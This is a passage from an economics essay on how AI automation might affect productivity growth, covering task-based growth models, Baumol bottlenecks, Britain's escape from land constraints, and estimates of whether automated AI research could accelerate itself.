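Part of the difference comes from judgements about which tasks AI can do. The Penn Wharton Budget Model counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. It finds that 42% of jobs are exposed and that these earn 40% of labour income. This is almost twice Acemoglu's estimate, which must therefore be a little over 20%. But if firms saved 30% on 20% of the economy, TFP would rise by 6% in a decade, or about 0.6 points a year. For the gain to be below 0.1 points a year, firms would have to hand over only about a sixth of that work to AI within ten years, or save much less than 30% on it. The main disagreement is therefore about how quickly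 firms will find it worthwhile to adopt AI. The histories of steam and electricity make a slow pace plausible, but AI has spread rapidly among workers so far, which makes Acemoglu's pace look too slow.

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues estimate in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025) that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, which specialise in finance and information services. They estimate gains up to 50% smaller in several other large economies. These figures are higher partly because they measure output per worker rather than TFP.

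### Why these forecasts barely depend on the Baumol effect

In the 2026 study by Filippucci and colleagues, AI helps most in knowledge-intensive services and least in manual work, so a Baumol effect could slow economy-wide growth. They find this effect stays small if buyers switch fairly easily between industries' products, or if labour and capital can move freely between industries.

Moving workers into slowly improving industries helps growth. Suppose that productivity doubles in software but stays the same in nursing, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If nobody can change jobs, the price of software falls so much that software's income relative to nursing drops by half. If workers can move, some programmers become nurses, the price of software falls less, and its relative income drops by only 29%. People get more nursing, which they value more than additional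 software. Baumol's growth rate still falls as workers move, but it would fall further if they could not.

The size of the assumed gain matters even more. In the highest case in the table, a 30% gain in 31% of the economy, total output rises by 8.5% with a fixed share and by 7.7% with an elasticity of 0.5 and no movement of workers. These results differ by less than a tenth, so it hardly matters which elasticity is right.

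If AI instead made the same tasks ten times as productive, output would rise 104% with the tasks' share of the economy fixed. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it would rise 61% if workers can move freely and 39% if they cannot. Spread over ten years, these gains would add 7.4, 4.9 and 3.3 percentage points a year to growth, respectively.

A 30% gain may well be too low. The studies behind it tested AI tools from 2020 to 2023, such as an assistant that suggested replies to customer-service staff. But Jones noted in a May 2026 talk that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had done better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. If such gains spread from coding to the rest of cognitive work, Acemoglu's forecast and the others in the table will be far too low. Growth would still fall well short of 30% a year unless AI also took over the tasks that these calculations hold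 fixed.

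## What happens as more tasks are automated

The calculations so far estimate how much the economy gains when AI gets better at a fixed list of tasks. Over decades, that list grows. Farmers once threshed grain by hand, and now one combine harvester does the work of dozens of people. Typists and lift attendants have almost vanished. If AI keeps taking over new tasks, growth depends on how fast the number of tasks left to people shrinks and whether it ever reaches zero.

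### How the task model works

Economists study this with a model in which production requires many tasks, and extra work on one cannot make up for a failure in another. Jones gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, destroyed in 1986 by one faulty rubber seal. Ordinary products have weak links too. A phone must be designed, made, marketed and sold, and a brilliant design earns little if no factory can build it.

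Jones and Tonetti use the same formula as before, but with a term for every task in the economy instead of just two:

Y = Z·[a₁·Y₁^ρ + a₂·Y₂^ρ + a₃·Y₃^ρ + …]^(1/ρ)

Y₁ is the output of the first task and a₁ is its weight, and so on down the list. Z stands for improvements that help every task at once. At their elasticity of 0.3, ρ is about −2.3. Firms can do each task with machines, with workers or with both:

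Yᵢ = (kᵢ × machines on task i) + (lᵢ × workers on task i)

Here kᵢ is what one machine produces at task i and lᵢ is what one worker produces. Machines and workers are perfect substitutes within a task, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another. A firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker.

Suppose a worker costs $20 an hour and makes 10 units, while a machine costs $30 an hour and makes 12. Each unit costs $2.00 from the worker and $2.50 from the machine, so the firm keeps the worker. If the machine's output rises 5% a year, it reaches 15 units an hour in the fifth year. Its units then also cost $2.00, and the firm switches. The switch saves nothing at first, but twenty years later the machine makes 40 units an hour at 75 cents each. The gain from automation therefore comes after the switch, because a machine that improves quickly now does the task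 instead of a worker who improves slowly.

Automation also changes how many workers and machines each task gets. Workers move into the tasks not yet automated, which raises output if those tasks were the weak links. The existing machines cover more tasks, so each automated task gets fewer of them until firms invest in more.

### When every task is automated, and when one is not

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this model to AI in a 2019 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth". They found that growth can explode if AI automates all tasks in both research and production, but that the tasks AI cannot do may hold growth back.

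If machines do everything, output depends only on how many machines there are and how good they are. Suppose machines and buildings worth $100 produce $40 of output a year, the economy reinvests a fifth of that output, and 5% of this capital wears out each year. The capital stock and output then both grow by 0.2 × 40% − 5% = 3% a year. Doubling the productivity of the capital would raise growth to 11%, and quadrupling it would raise growth to 27%. If the machines also do the research that improves them, the growth rate keeps rising.

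If people still have to do one essential task, output can never exceed a fixed multiple of the amount of that task they do. Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at it, and the economy ends up concentrated in Baumol's slow sector. Jones and Tonetti suggest that helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class may need people for at least several decades.

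A permanent weak link limits long-run growth, but output can still grow a great deal before reaching that limit. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that earn 95% of income. By the formula for free tasks in the previous section, output rises 3.6-fold if nobody changes jobs. If all the freed workers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, output would rise 72-fold. Spread over fifty years, those gains amount to 2.6% and 8.9% of extra growth a year.

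Most of the gain also arrives late. If nobody changes jobs, making half of the economy's tasks free raises output by 35%, while making 90% of them free raises it to 2.7 times its original level, and 99% to 7.2 times. Erdil and Besiroglu worked through a case in which full automation eventually makes the world economy 100 times as large, and found that the harder it is to substitute one task for another, the more of the growth comes at the end. They consider slow automation one of the more compelling reasons why explosive growth might not happen, but still think it unlikely to prevent such growth, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

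### How much past growth came from automation

These results show what could happen but give no dates, which depend on how fast firms automate. Jones and Tonetti therefore measured automation in American business from 1950 to 2023. In their model, TFP growth has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (yearly improvement of machines − yearly improvement of people)

Baseline growth combines growth from people getting better at their own tasks with growth from all other sources. To separate the two, Jones and Tonetti needed the automation rate, the fraction of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. No statistical agency publishes this rate.

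The automation estimates come from Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. For each industry, the tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that the industry had needed throughout the period, such as fitting windscreens in car factories. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task in successive decades. Averaged over all tasks, the automated share of American business was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. That implies that firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. The method is rough. For example, the instructions for the car industry refer to the fraction of farms that had automated each task.

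Jones and Tonetti also had to assume that firms tend to start by automating the tasks that take the most human labour. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, while walking and seeing, which people do without effort, tend to be hard for machines.

On these assumptions, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Baseline growth was at most −0.1% a year, so people hardly improved at the tasks they kept. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible. Without a computer, a graduate today probably inverts a matrix or writes an essay about as well as a graduate did in 1950.

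Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving at their actual pace after 1950 but firms had automated no more tasks. At least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, or about 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points a year. Through the shrinking share described in the previous section, the tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, instead of reaching 42%, and further improvements in those machines would have added almost nothing. Freezing automation in a single industry removed at least 20% of TFP growth in computer manufacturing, 28% in farming, 50% in software and retailing, and 57% in car manufacturing. Most of these figures are below 87% partly because the freeze starts in 1987, which leaves fewer years for the losses to build up.

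If this analysis is right, twentieth-century growth came more from using fast-improving machines for new tasks than from rapid progress on a fixed set of tasks. AI that became superhuman at coding but didn't spread to other tasks would resemble an economy in which the set of automated tasks stopped growing.

### How far the result depends on one estimate

The table gives Jones and Tonetti's results for American private business under other assumptions. The first two rows are in percentage points a year.

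| Result | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth, at most | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead over people, at least | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

A loss of 134% means that TFP would have fallen. The conclusion holds across the three elasticities but not at half the automation rate, where the machines' lead almost disappears and in software becomes negative. Jones and Tonetti leave the last cell blank, but their method makes the lost growth equal to the machines' lead times the fall in capital's share. That is at most 0.1 × 0.42, or 0.04 percentage points out of 1.2, so the method could guarantee a loss of only a few per cent. The true loss could be larger, because these are minimum figures.

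The automation rate would be half of what Deep Research found if machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and do 64% today, instead of 81%. The AI tool drew up and graded the list of tasks itself, and its estimate could easily be wrong by that much, especially since it put retailing at only about 50%. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key weak link in their results. That version put the machines' lead at 5 points or more and the share of growth lost at essentially 100%. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the measurement many times to see how much it varies.

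### Two simulations of the next decades

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on research, which adds to a stock of ideas. Ideas make machines much better and people slightly better, so firms automate more tasks, output rises and there is more to spend on research. Ideas also get harder to find. The returns to research are only one third, meaning that cumulative research effort must double three times for the stock of ideas to double once.

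The simulations use two speeds of progress. In one, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American business since 1950. In the other, machines in every industry improve as they did in computer manufacturing, where the gap was 9.5 points. Each speed is combined with three assumptions about automation: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero.

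If past patterns continue, annual growth in income per person rises from 2.0% to only about 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth, equivalent to about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. The three endings look almost the same for the next 75 years. Balsinde's summary of a February talk, *Past Automation and Future AI*, reports that with full automation, income becomes infinite after about two centuries. This means the model's growth rate rises without limit. No real economy could have infinite income, so something the model leaves out, such as energy or raw materials, would have to limit growth first.

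If every industry improves like computer manufacturing, growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Income per person would be 2.4 times what constant growth would have given by 2040, and 7.4 times by 2050. Growth would reach 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, only in the 2050s, but income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

This faster path starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% and reaches about 5% by 2026, more than twice the actual American rate, so it does not describe the economy so far. It is more useful as a picture of what would follow if machines everywhere later began to improve like computers.

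The figures have changed with each version. Jones presented new ones in a May 2026 talk and called the fast case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

| Simulation result | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patterns: income above trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Computer pace: growth in 2030 | – | 6.1% | 7.3% |
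| Computer pace: growth in 2040 | – | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The slow case has hardly changed, but growth in the fast case now reaches double digits by 2040. What one concludes from the paper therefore depends a good deal on which case one finds more likely.

The strength of the feedback explains why they differ so much. If output rises by 1%, the extra research and automation eventually raise output by a further F%. When F is below one, each round of the loop is weaker than the last, and growth settles at a steady rate. When F is above one, each round is stronger and growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula:

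F ≈ (yearly improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − elasticity)) ÷ yearly growth of output

With past patterns, F is (0.5% + 1.7% ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3%, or just under one. At the computer industry's automation rate of 4%, it is about two. The exact figures are 0.95 and 2.06. The slow case is so close to one that small changes can greatly alter long-run growth. With F at 0.95, growth would reach 19% a year, but only after a very long time. Halving the automation rate cuts F to 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3%. Raising the elasticity to 0.5 lifts F to 1.3, so growth eventually explodes. Even with F at two, the weak links delay the explosion. A simple equation with the same feedback and starting growth reaches infinity in 23 years, but the full model takes almost 40.

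### Whether AI will automate faster than computers did

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the model has nothing specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago, and its parameter values come from decades when no machine could write software or hold a conversation. If AI changes those values, extrapolating from the past amounts to assuming that automation will be slow.

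Coey suggests several changes to the model, including letting firms aim their research at whichever task is holding them back, since that is most profitable. The model instead has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task. Firms also targeted bottlenecks after 1950, so the measured automation rate already includes the effect. The objection matters only if AI makes such targeting more effective than it used to be.

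Coey also proposes counting AI systems as digital workers, with a separate stock that grows with investment in AI. In Jones and Tonetti's model, an AI system that does a task is already a machine. Counting it as a worker instead would change little unless the stock of AI systems could grow much faster than other capital. Coey has a point that it could, because a company can copy a trained system onto as many chips as it can buy, while a new hospital takes years to build. Another suggestion is that workers and machines may do a bottleneck task together, so that AI makes a nurse faster without replacing the nurse. The model excludes this because it assumes that a better machine doesn't help a person doing the same task.

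Coey's most serious complaint is that research in the model uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so it becomes automated only as fast as shops and farms do. If AI automates research first, the feedback loop could speed up long before most other work changes. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions to the model is far easier than building them.

In a July 2026 essay, Bayesian Investor accepts the model's structure but disputes its speed. By then, the version under discussion used an elasticity of 0.2, and its fastest case had growth of 13% in 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by that year, mainly because general-purpose robots should match a typical human worker around the end of the 2020s. Jones and Tonetti's data stop between 2017 and 2023, too early to capture a technology that learns one task and transfers the skill to others. Bayesian Investor expects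 that by about 2030 AI will exceed human productivity at the tasks Jones and Tonetti consider hard to automate, or at least those that matter for growth, and that the remaining weak links will be things like energy rather than labour.

The formula for F suggests that Jones's slow growth depends substantially on the automation rate, although Bayesian Investor also attributes it almost entirely to the low elasticity. Raising the automation rate from 1.7% to 4% doubles F, while raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 increases it by only a third. The claim that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak link is only partly right. An economy without human tasks could grow as fast as it could build machines, but the slowest-improving machines, or the power supply, would then limit growth as people had.

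The disagreement is therefore about how fast tasks are automated. Jones and Tonetti call their two cases extremes and expect reality to be a mix of them. But computer manufacturing automated only about 4% of its remaining human tasks a year, a rate that takes about 17 years to automate half of them. If AI and robots took over half of the remaining tasks within five years, the rate would be about 14%, which neither simulation covers.

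The evidence on speed depends on the kind of work. In software, AI has improved much faster than any rate in the simulations. Jones cites measurements by the research group METR in an essay that 冷眸 (2026) published in Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来*. In 2020, AI could complete software tasks that take a person about nine seconds, with a 50% success rate. By June 2024 the figure was eleven minutes, and by the middle of 2026 it was twelve hours. (Jones has been on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic since the end of June 2026, though the essay was already in proof when the company made contact.)

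Jones points to slower cases of automation outside software. In 2005 self-driving cars finished a race held by the US defence research agency, but more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. There are more radiologists now than then, and they earn more, since their job includes much besides reading scans. According to the blog Future Economist, Jones granted at a lecture in Berkeley that technologists had been right about AI's progress over the past few years. The blog adds that they may still underestimate the obstacles to putting AI to use.

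Both sets of cases fit the model. One program can finish each of METR's tasks alone, whereas driving and medicine include rare situations, physical work and legal responsibility. Together, the cases imply a rate well above 1.7% a year for work done on computers, but not yet for physical work. A forecast of 30% growth by 2040 depends on physical work catching up within a few years.

### Whether firms can redesign a task away

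The model also assumes a fixed list of tasks, each essential. A firm can sometimes avoid a bottleneck by changing the product or the process so that it no longer needs the task. Jones and Tonetti respond that new methods count as better ways of doing an old task. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. In the model, each new method makes machines or workers more productive at tilling. They also tried a more complicated version in which new products bring new tasks, and say that it gave many of the same predictions.

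The answer works if tasks are as broad as tilling, but the tasks on the measured lists are often narrower. One example from the car industry is "engine assembly". A company that switches to electric cars no longer needs to assemble petrol engines, even though it has not automated that task. On a narrow list, tasks can vanish this way, and the remaining human tasks are less essential than the model assumes. Tasks on a broad list don't vanish, but switching between methods becomes easier and the automated share becomes harder to define. Either way, redesign probably makes weak links less binding than an elasticity of 0.3 implies, though the fixed list makes it impossible to tell by how much.

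### Land as a bottleneck that Britain got past

Land was once a weak link in Britain's economy, and no invention could produce more of it. It supplied food, timber, firewood, wool and fodder for horses. As long as the economy depended on land, a larger population meant less land per person and lower wages. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimate that until about 1600, English wages rose only when the population fell.

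The pattern then broke. The population rose by about 45% between 1750 and 1800, yet wages did not fall, and they grew more in the sixty years after 1800 than in the previous two centuries. Land rents stayed almost flat even though wages were higher and more people and capital were using the same land, so land must have become less important. Coal is the obvious reason, since a mine supplies heat and power from very little land. The economic historians Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke found that closeness to coalfields explained much of the growth of European cities, but only after 1750.

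This evidence suggests that substituting coal for land might have been enough to produce Britain's acceleration without any other rise in productivity, which a rough calculation can test. In medieval times, 45% more people would have cut wages by at least a quarter, so each extra 1% of population lowered wages by about 0.8%. In the early eighteenth century, output grew by 0.7% a year and population by about 0.4%, so output per person grew by 0.3%. Scarce land reduced that growth by about 0.3 percentage points (0.8 × 0.4). Without this constraint, output per person would have grown by about 0.6% a year.

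Suppose that land had stopped mattering and the only other change was that population growth rose to 1.1%, as it did after 1770. Output would have grown by 0.6% + 1.1% = 1.7% a year. Crafts's figure for the middle of the nineteenth century is 2.4%. If output had still depended on land as before, it would have grown by only about 0.8%. The escape from land therefore accounts for about 0.9 points of an acceleration of 1.7 points, or roughly half. This estimate overstates the effect of land, because the earlier fall in wages also reflected a shortage of tools and buildings, which people could have made more of.

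So substitution was important but not sufficient. Output per hour grew by 1.1% a year between 1830 and 1860, about twice the rate that the end of the land constraint alone would have allowed. Substitution can explain some of the difference, because people who no longer depend on land can keep investing in machines without running into the old limit, but growth also required the invention of machines worth buying.

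Steam supplied little power before 1830, so much of coal's early effect must have come from heating homes and furnaces. Britain also got around its limited land by importing food and raw cotton, which amounts to using other countries' land. A single country can do this, but the whole world can't do it at once.

The British case shows that an economy can get round a centuries-old bottleneck, but also that this can happen slowly and the result can be modest. Land was one of several limits and earned about 15% of income in the growth accounts. After coal eased that limit, Britain still needed workers for nearly everything, and growth settled near 2.4%. Labour earned 65% of income in American business between 1950 and 2023, so replacing it would matter much more than replacing land did. If machines could do all the work, the only inputs that people could not build more of would be land, energy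 and raw materials.

Flat rents were a sign that land no longer held back growth. The equivalent sign for labour might be a fall in its share of income, which has not dropped much in the 2020s. But a steady labour share would not rule out an economic takeoff. In Jones and Tonetti's middle scenario, the human share of tasks shrinks without reaching zero, and capital's share of income stays at about 37% even as growth explodes. Labour keeps its share because the few remaining human tasks become scarce and highly paid.

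## Whether AI research can accelerate by itself

Jones and Tonetti's simulations automate research no faster than shops and farms. AI companies, by contrast, are automating their own research first. AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. If AI took over the rest of the work too, the loop in which AI builds better AI could run on the same chips. Whether this loop would speed up or fade depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much computing power the research needs.

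### The feedback equation

Most models of the loop borrow an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technical progress in the whole economy:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here A is software quality, such as the useful work a model does per unit of computing, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is research effort. The exponent λ determines how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at the same time, and it is below one if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

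growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

With a fixed staff and a β of one, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate, so a lab has to keep adding researchers to maintain its pace. Now suppose AI does all the research. A lab whose models need half as much computing can run twice as many of them on the same chips, so effort rises in proportion to quality. Replacing E with a constant k times A gives

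growth rate of A = k^λ·A^(λ−β)

Progress therefore accelerates only if λ exceeds β. Put another way, the returns to research, λ ÷ β, must be above one.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* works through an example. Averaging estimates from three fields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes log₂(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, the tenfold rise takes about 17 months. At that point, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

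A λ above one is odd, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Most versions of the model rule this out. But lowering λ to one while keeping the same returns only lengthens the time from 17 months to about 23.

If the arithmetic continues, software quality becomes infinite after 19 months, so the equation must fail before then. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves that progress cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the time for each trip around the loop shrinks towards zero. In the example, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, and a large training run can take longer. Labs can improve a finished model without retraining it, and one run can combine several improvements, so progress could still be very fast, but the loop could not keep accelerating forever.

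The example also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the jump when AI first takes over the research. OpenAI has enough computing to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and models produce about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. If none of the computing served customers, it could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. For a lab with 5,000 researchers, effort would rise 4,000-fold. Taken literally, the equation makes progress 4,000 times faster overnight if λ is one, but only 26 times faster if λ is 0.39. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, object that the equation sets no limit on how much research can be done in parallel. Experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

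### Estimates of the returns to research

Estimating the returns requires one series for software quality and another for the effort behind it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, had unusually good data on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They converted each new version's gain in playing strength into the computing time it would save, and measured effort by the number of tests developers ran each day. They estimated λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and returns of 0.83. With these values, the feedback equation implies that progress would slow gradually, with each doubling of quality taking about 6% longer than the last.

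For AI models, the data are poorer. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by published papers and quality by estimated average rates of efficiency improvement. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compared the annual fall in the cost of running models, about 2.5-fold, with the annual growth in frontier labs' staff, about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is 1.07.

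| Software | Central estimate | Range | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | tests per day |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | papers |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | papers |
| AI models in general (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | staff at frontier labs |

All of these are well above the 0.25 to 0.32 that Erdil and colleagues give for the American economy, so software research is more likely to accelerate by itself than research in general. But most of the ranges include 1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, reviewed similar figures and put the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50%, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

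The growth model *GATE* (2025) uses returns of 1.25 for AI software, based on fields such as computer vision and chess, but these figures may not apply to frontier AI. Chess engines are unusually easy to improve because developers can play two versions against each other and count the wins. The chess estimate also measures effort by the number of tests, which use computing power, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if the number of researchers grew and computing power did not. The largest single improvement to the chess engine Stockfish came in 2020, when developers added a small neural network, a technique with a long history outside chess.

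Borrowed ideas affect the vision and language estimates too. Many language models use residual connections, which were inspired by computer vision work that a count of language papers would not include. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academic research would raise the estimated returns, because research effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in the labs.

A different problem probably makes the estimates too high. Computing power grew rapidly in the same years, and some software improvements help only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software might improve more slowly than the historical record suggests.

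### Whether researchers can replace computing

AI research uses computing both to run AI researchers and to train trial models to test ideas. Automation increases the number of researchers but not the chips available for trials. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing makes up about two-thirds of research spending at frontier labs and staff one-third. If the elasticity of substitution between them is one, research effort grows only one-third as fast as the number of AI researchers. Software progress then accelerates by itself only if the returns to research exceed three or, equivalently, if one-third of the returns exceeds one. One-third of the estimated returns is 0.63 for language (from an estimate of 1.89) and 0.42 for vision, so neither meets the condition.

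If the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labor is above one, a lab can make up for scarce computing with more research labor, and the original condition for acceleration applies again. If it is below one, computing limits the feedback loop however many AI researchers there are. Acceleration would then require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this implausible, because a human team of constant size could then also have produced an intelligence explosion.

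Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how the ratio of computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their first model gave 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily replace computing. Their second gave −0.10. In theory the elasticity cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers cannot replace computing at all.

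The two models use the same data but define computing differently. In the first, computing means raw calculations, whose price fell steeply. Labs bought so many more that wages became a smaller part of their spending, which is what happens when buyers can easily substitute computing for labor. In the second, computing means experiments near the size of the largest AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet the share of spending on experiments still rose, which implies that labs had no good alternative to them. So the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with AI models.

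There are arguments for both definitions. Researchers already predict some of the behaviour of large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might get better at this. But an improvement that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and only an expensive test would show whether it does.

The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had one report on how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, which put research at a third of training, and they applied that ratio to every lab and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing that year on experiments and 10% on final training runs. That would put research at nine times training, although the two sources may define research and training differently. A constant error in this ratio would cancel out in the calculation. But if the ratio changed over time, the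 second model could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio also fixes the number of large experiments. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still called the evidence inconclusive. They suggested giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing, or asking managers whether they would gain more from twice the staff or twice the chips.

Even if computing does limit research, a large burst of progress remains possible. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with ρ at −0.2 (an elasticity of about 0.83), unlimited AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. With equal weights on labour and computing, the formula for X and Z gives 2⁵, or 32. Suppose a lab reached that speed at once and β were one, so that every doubling of software quality halved the pace. The pace would be back where it started after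 five doublings, but the lab would have completed them in about six months, compared with 22 months at a steady 4.5 months each.

### Cheaper models and more capable ones

The feedback equation assumes that more copies can make up for any shortage of talent. Tadepalli points out that, on this assumption, some number of first-year students would equal the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord makes the related point that when A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, while each worker stays as clever as before.

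Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of AI progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become weak links, as in the model of the whole economy. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and the AI workforce doesn't grow. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

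Tadepalli measures capability with METR's figures for the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research work divides between short and long tasks as Tadepalli assumes, each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the trend to software and the rest to computing. The resulting returns for capability are 3.45, far above the threshold of one, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing that experiments need, and including it could only make an explosion harder.

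The capability estimate may be too high, since the model assumes that AI can do every task shorter than a certain length, however much judgement the task takes. Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. Its AI systems did 1% of research and development work with only broad human oversight in March 2026, and 26% by August. The share of work not done this way therefore fell by a quarter in five months, whereas Tadepalli's rates, including the contribution of computing, imply a fall of about two-thirds. Part of the difference is probably because labs do not hand over every task as soon as AI can do it, but if the slower pace continued, the returns for capability would also be close to one.

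Automating only part of research can produce a spurt of progress that then stops. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary processes whose compute use adds up. If each uses half the compute and AI improves only one, then even cutting that one's compute to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Gains are also limited when a process is already near its maximum efficiency, since one that is 50% efficient can improve at most twofold.

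### What the evidence from 2026 measures

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' scores on many tests. By their calculation, progress would accelerate without more staff or chips if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. During that period, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive, a compounded 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the 15% threshold.

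The fourfold figure is probably too high, because workers tend to overestimate such gains and coding is only part of research. The average also doesn't show the rising trend. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% figure is therefore evidence that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but it is a weak basis for predicting 2027.

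Evidence on judgement, which many researchers expected to remain a human strength, has changed quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report a test of research decisions in which Anthropic's models from 2025 did better than people half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Better decisions could make up for scarce computing, because a lab that picks its experiments well needs to run fewer of them. But the test does not show how much computing this would save, or whether the skill carries over to experiments near the size of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu found no substitution at that scale in their second model.

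Judgement is also hard to score when research has no clear measure of success. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of safety-research proposals and estimated that experienced researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time. AI models' results are uneven even where success is easy to check. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

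The largest unknown is how fast software improves. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs exactly would remove 24%. Researchers typically estimate algorithmic progress as the part of AI progress that growth in computing doesn't explain, much as economists estimate TFP, and estimates of the computing used for models released since 2024 are uncertain. If those estimates overstate the growth of computing, researchers have underestimated the growth of software quality, and the true returns to research are higher than estimated.

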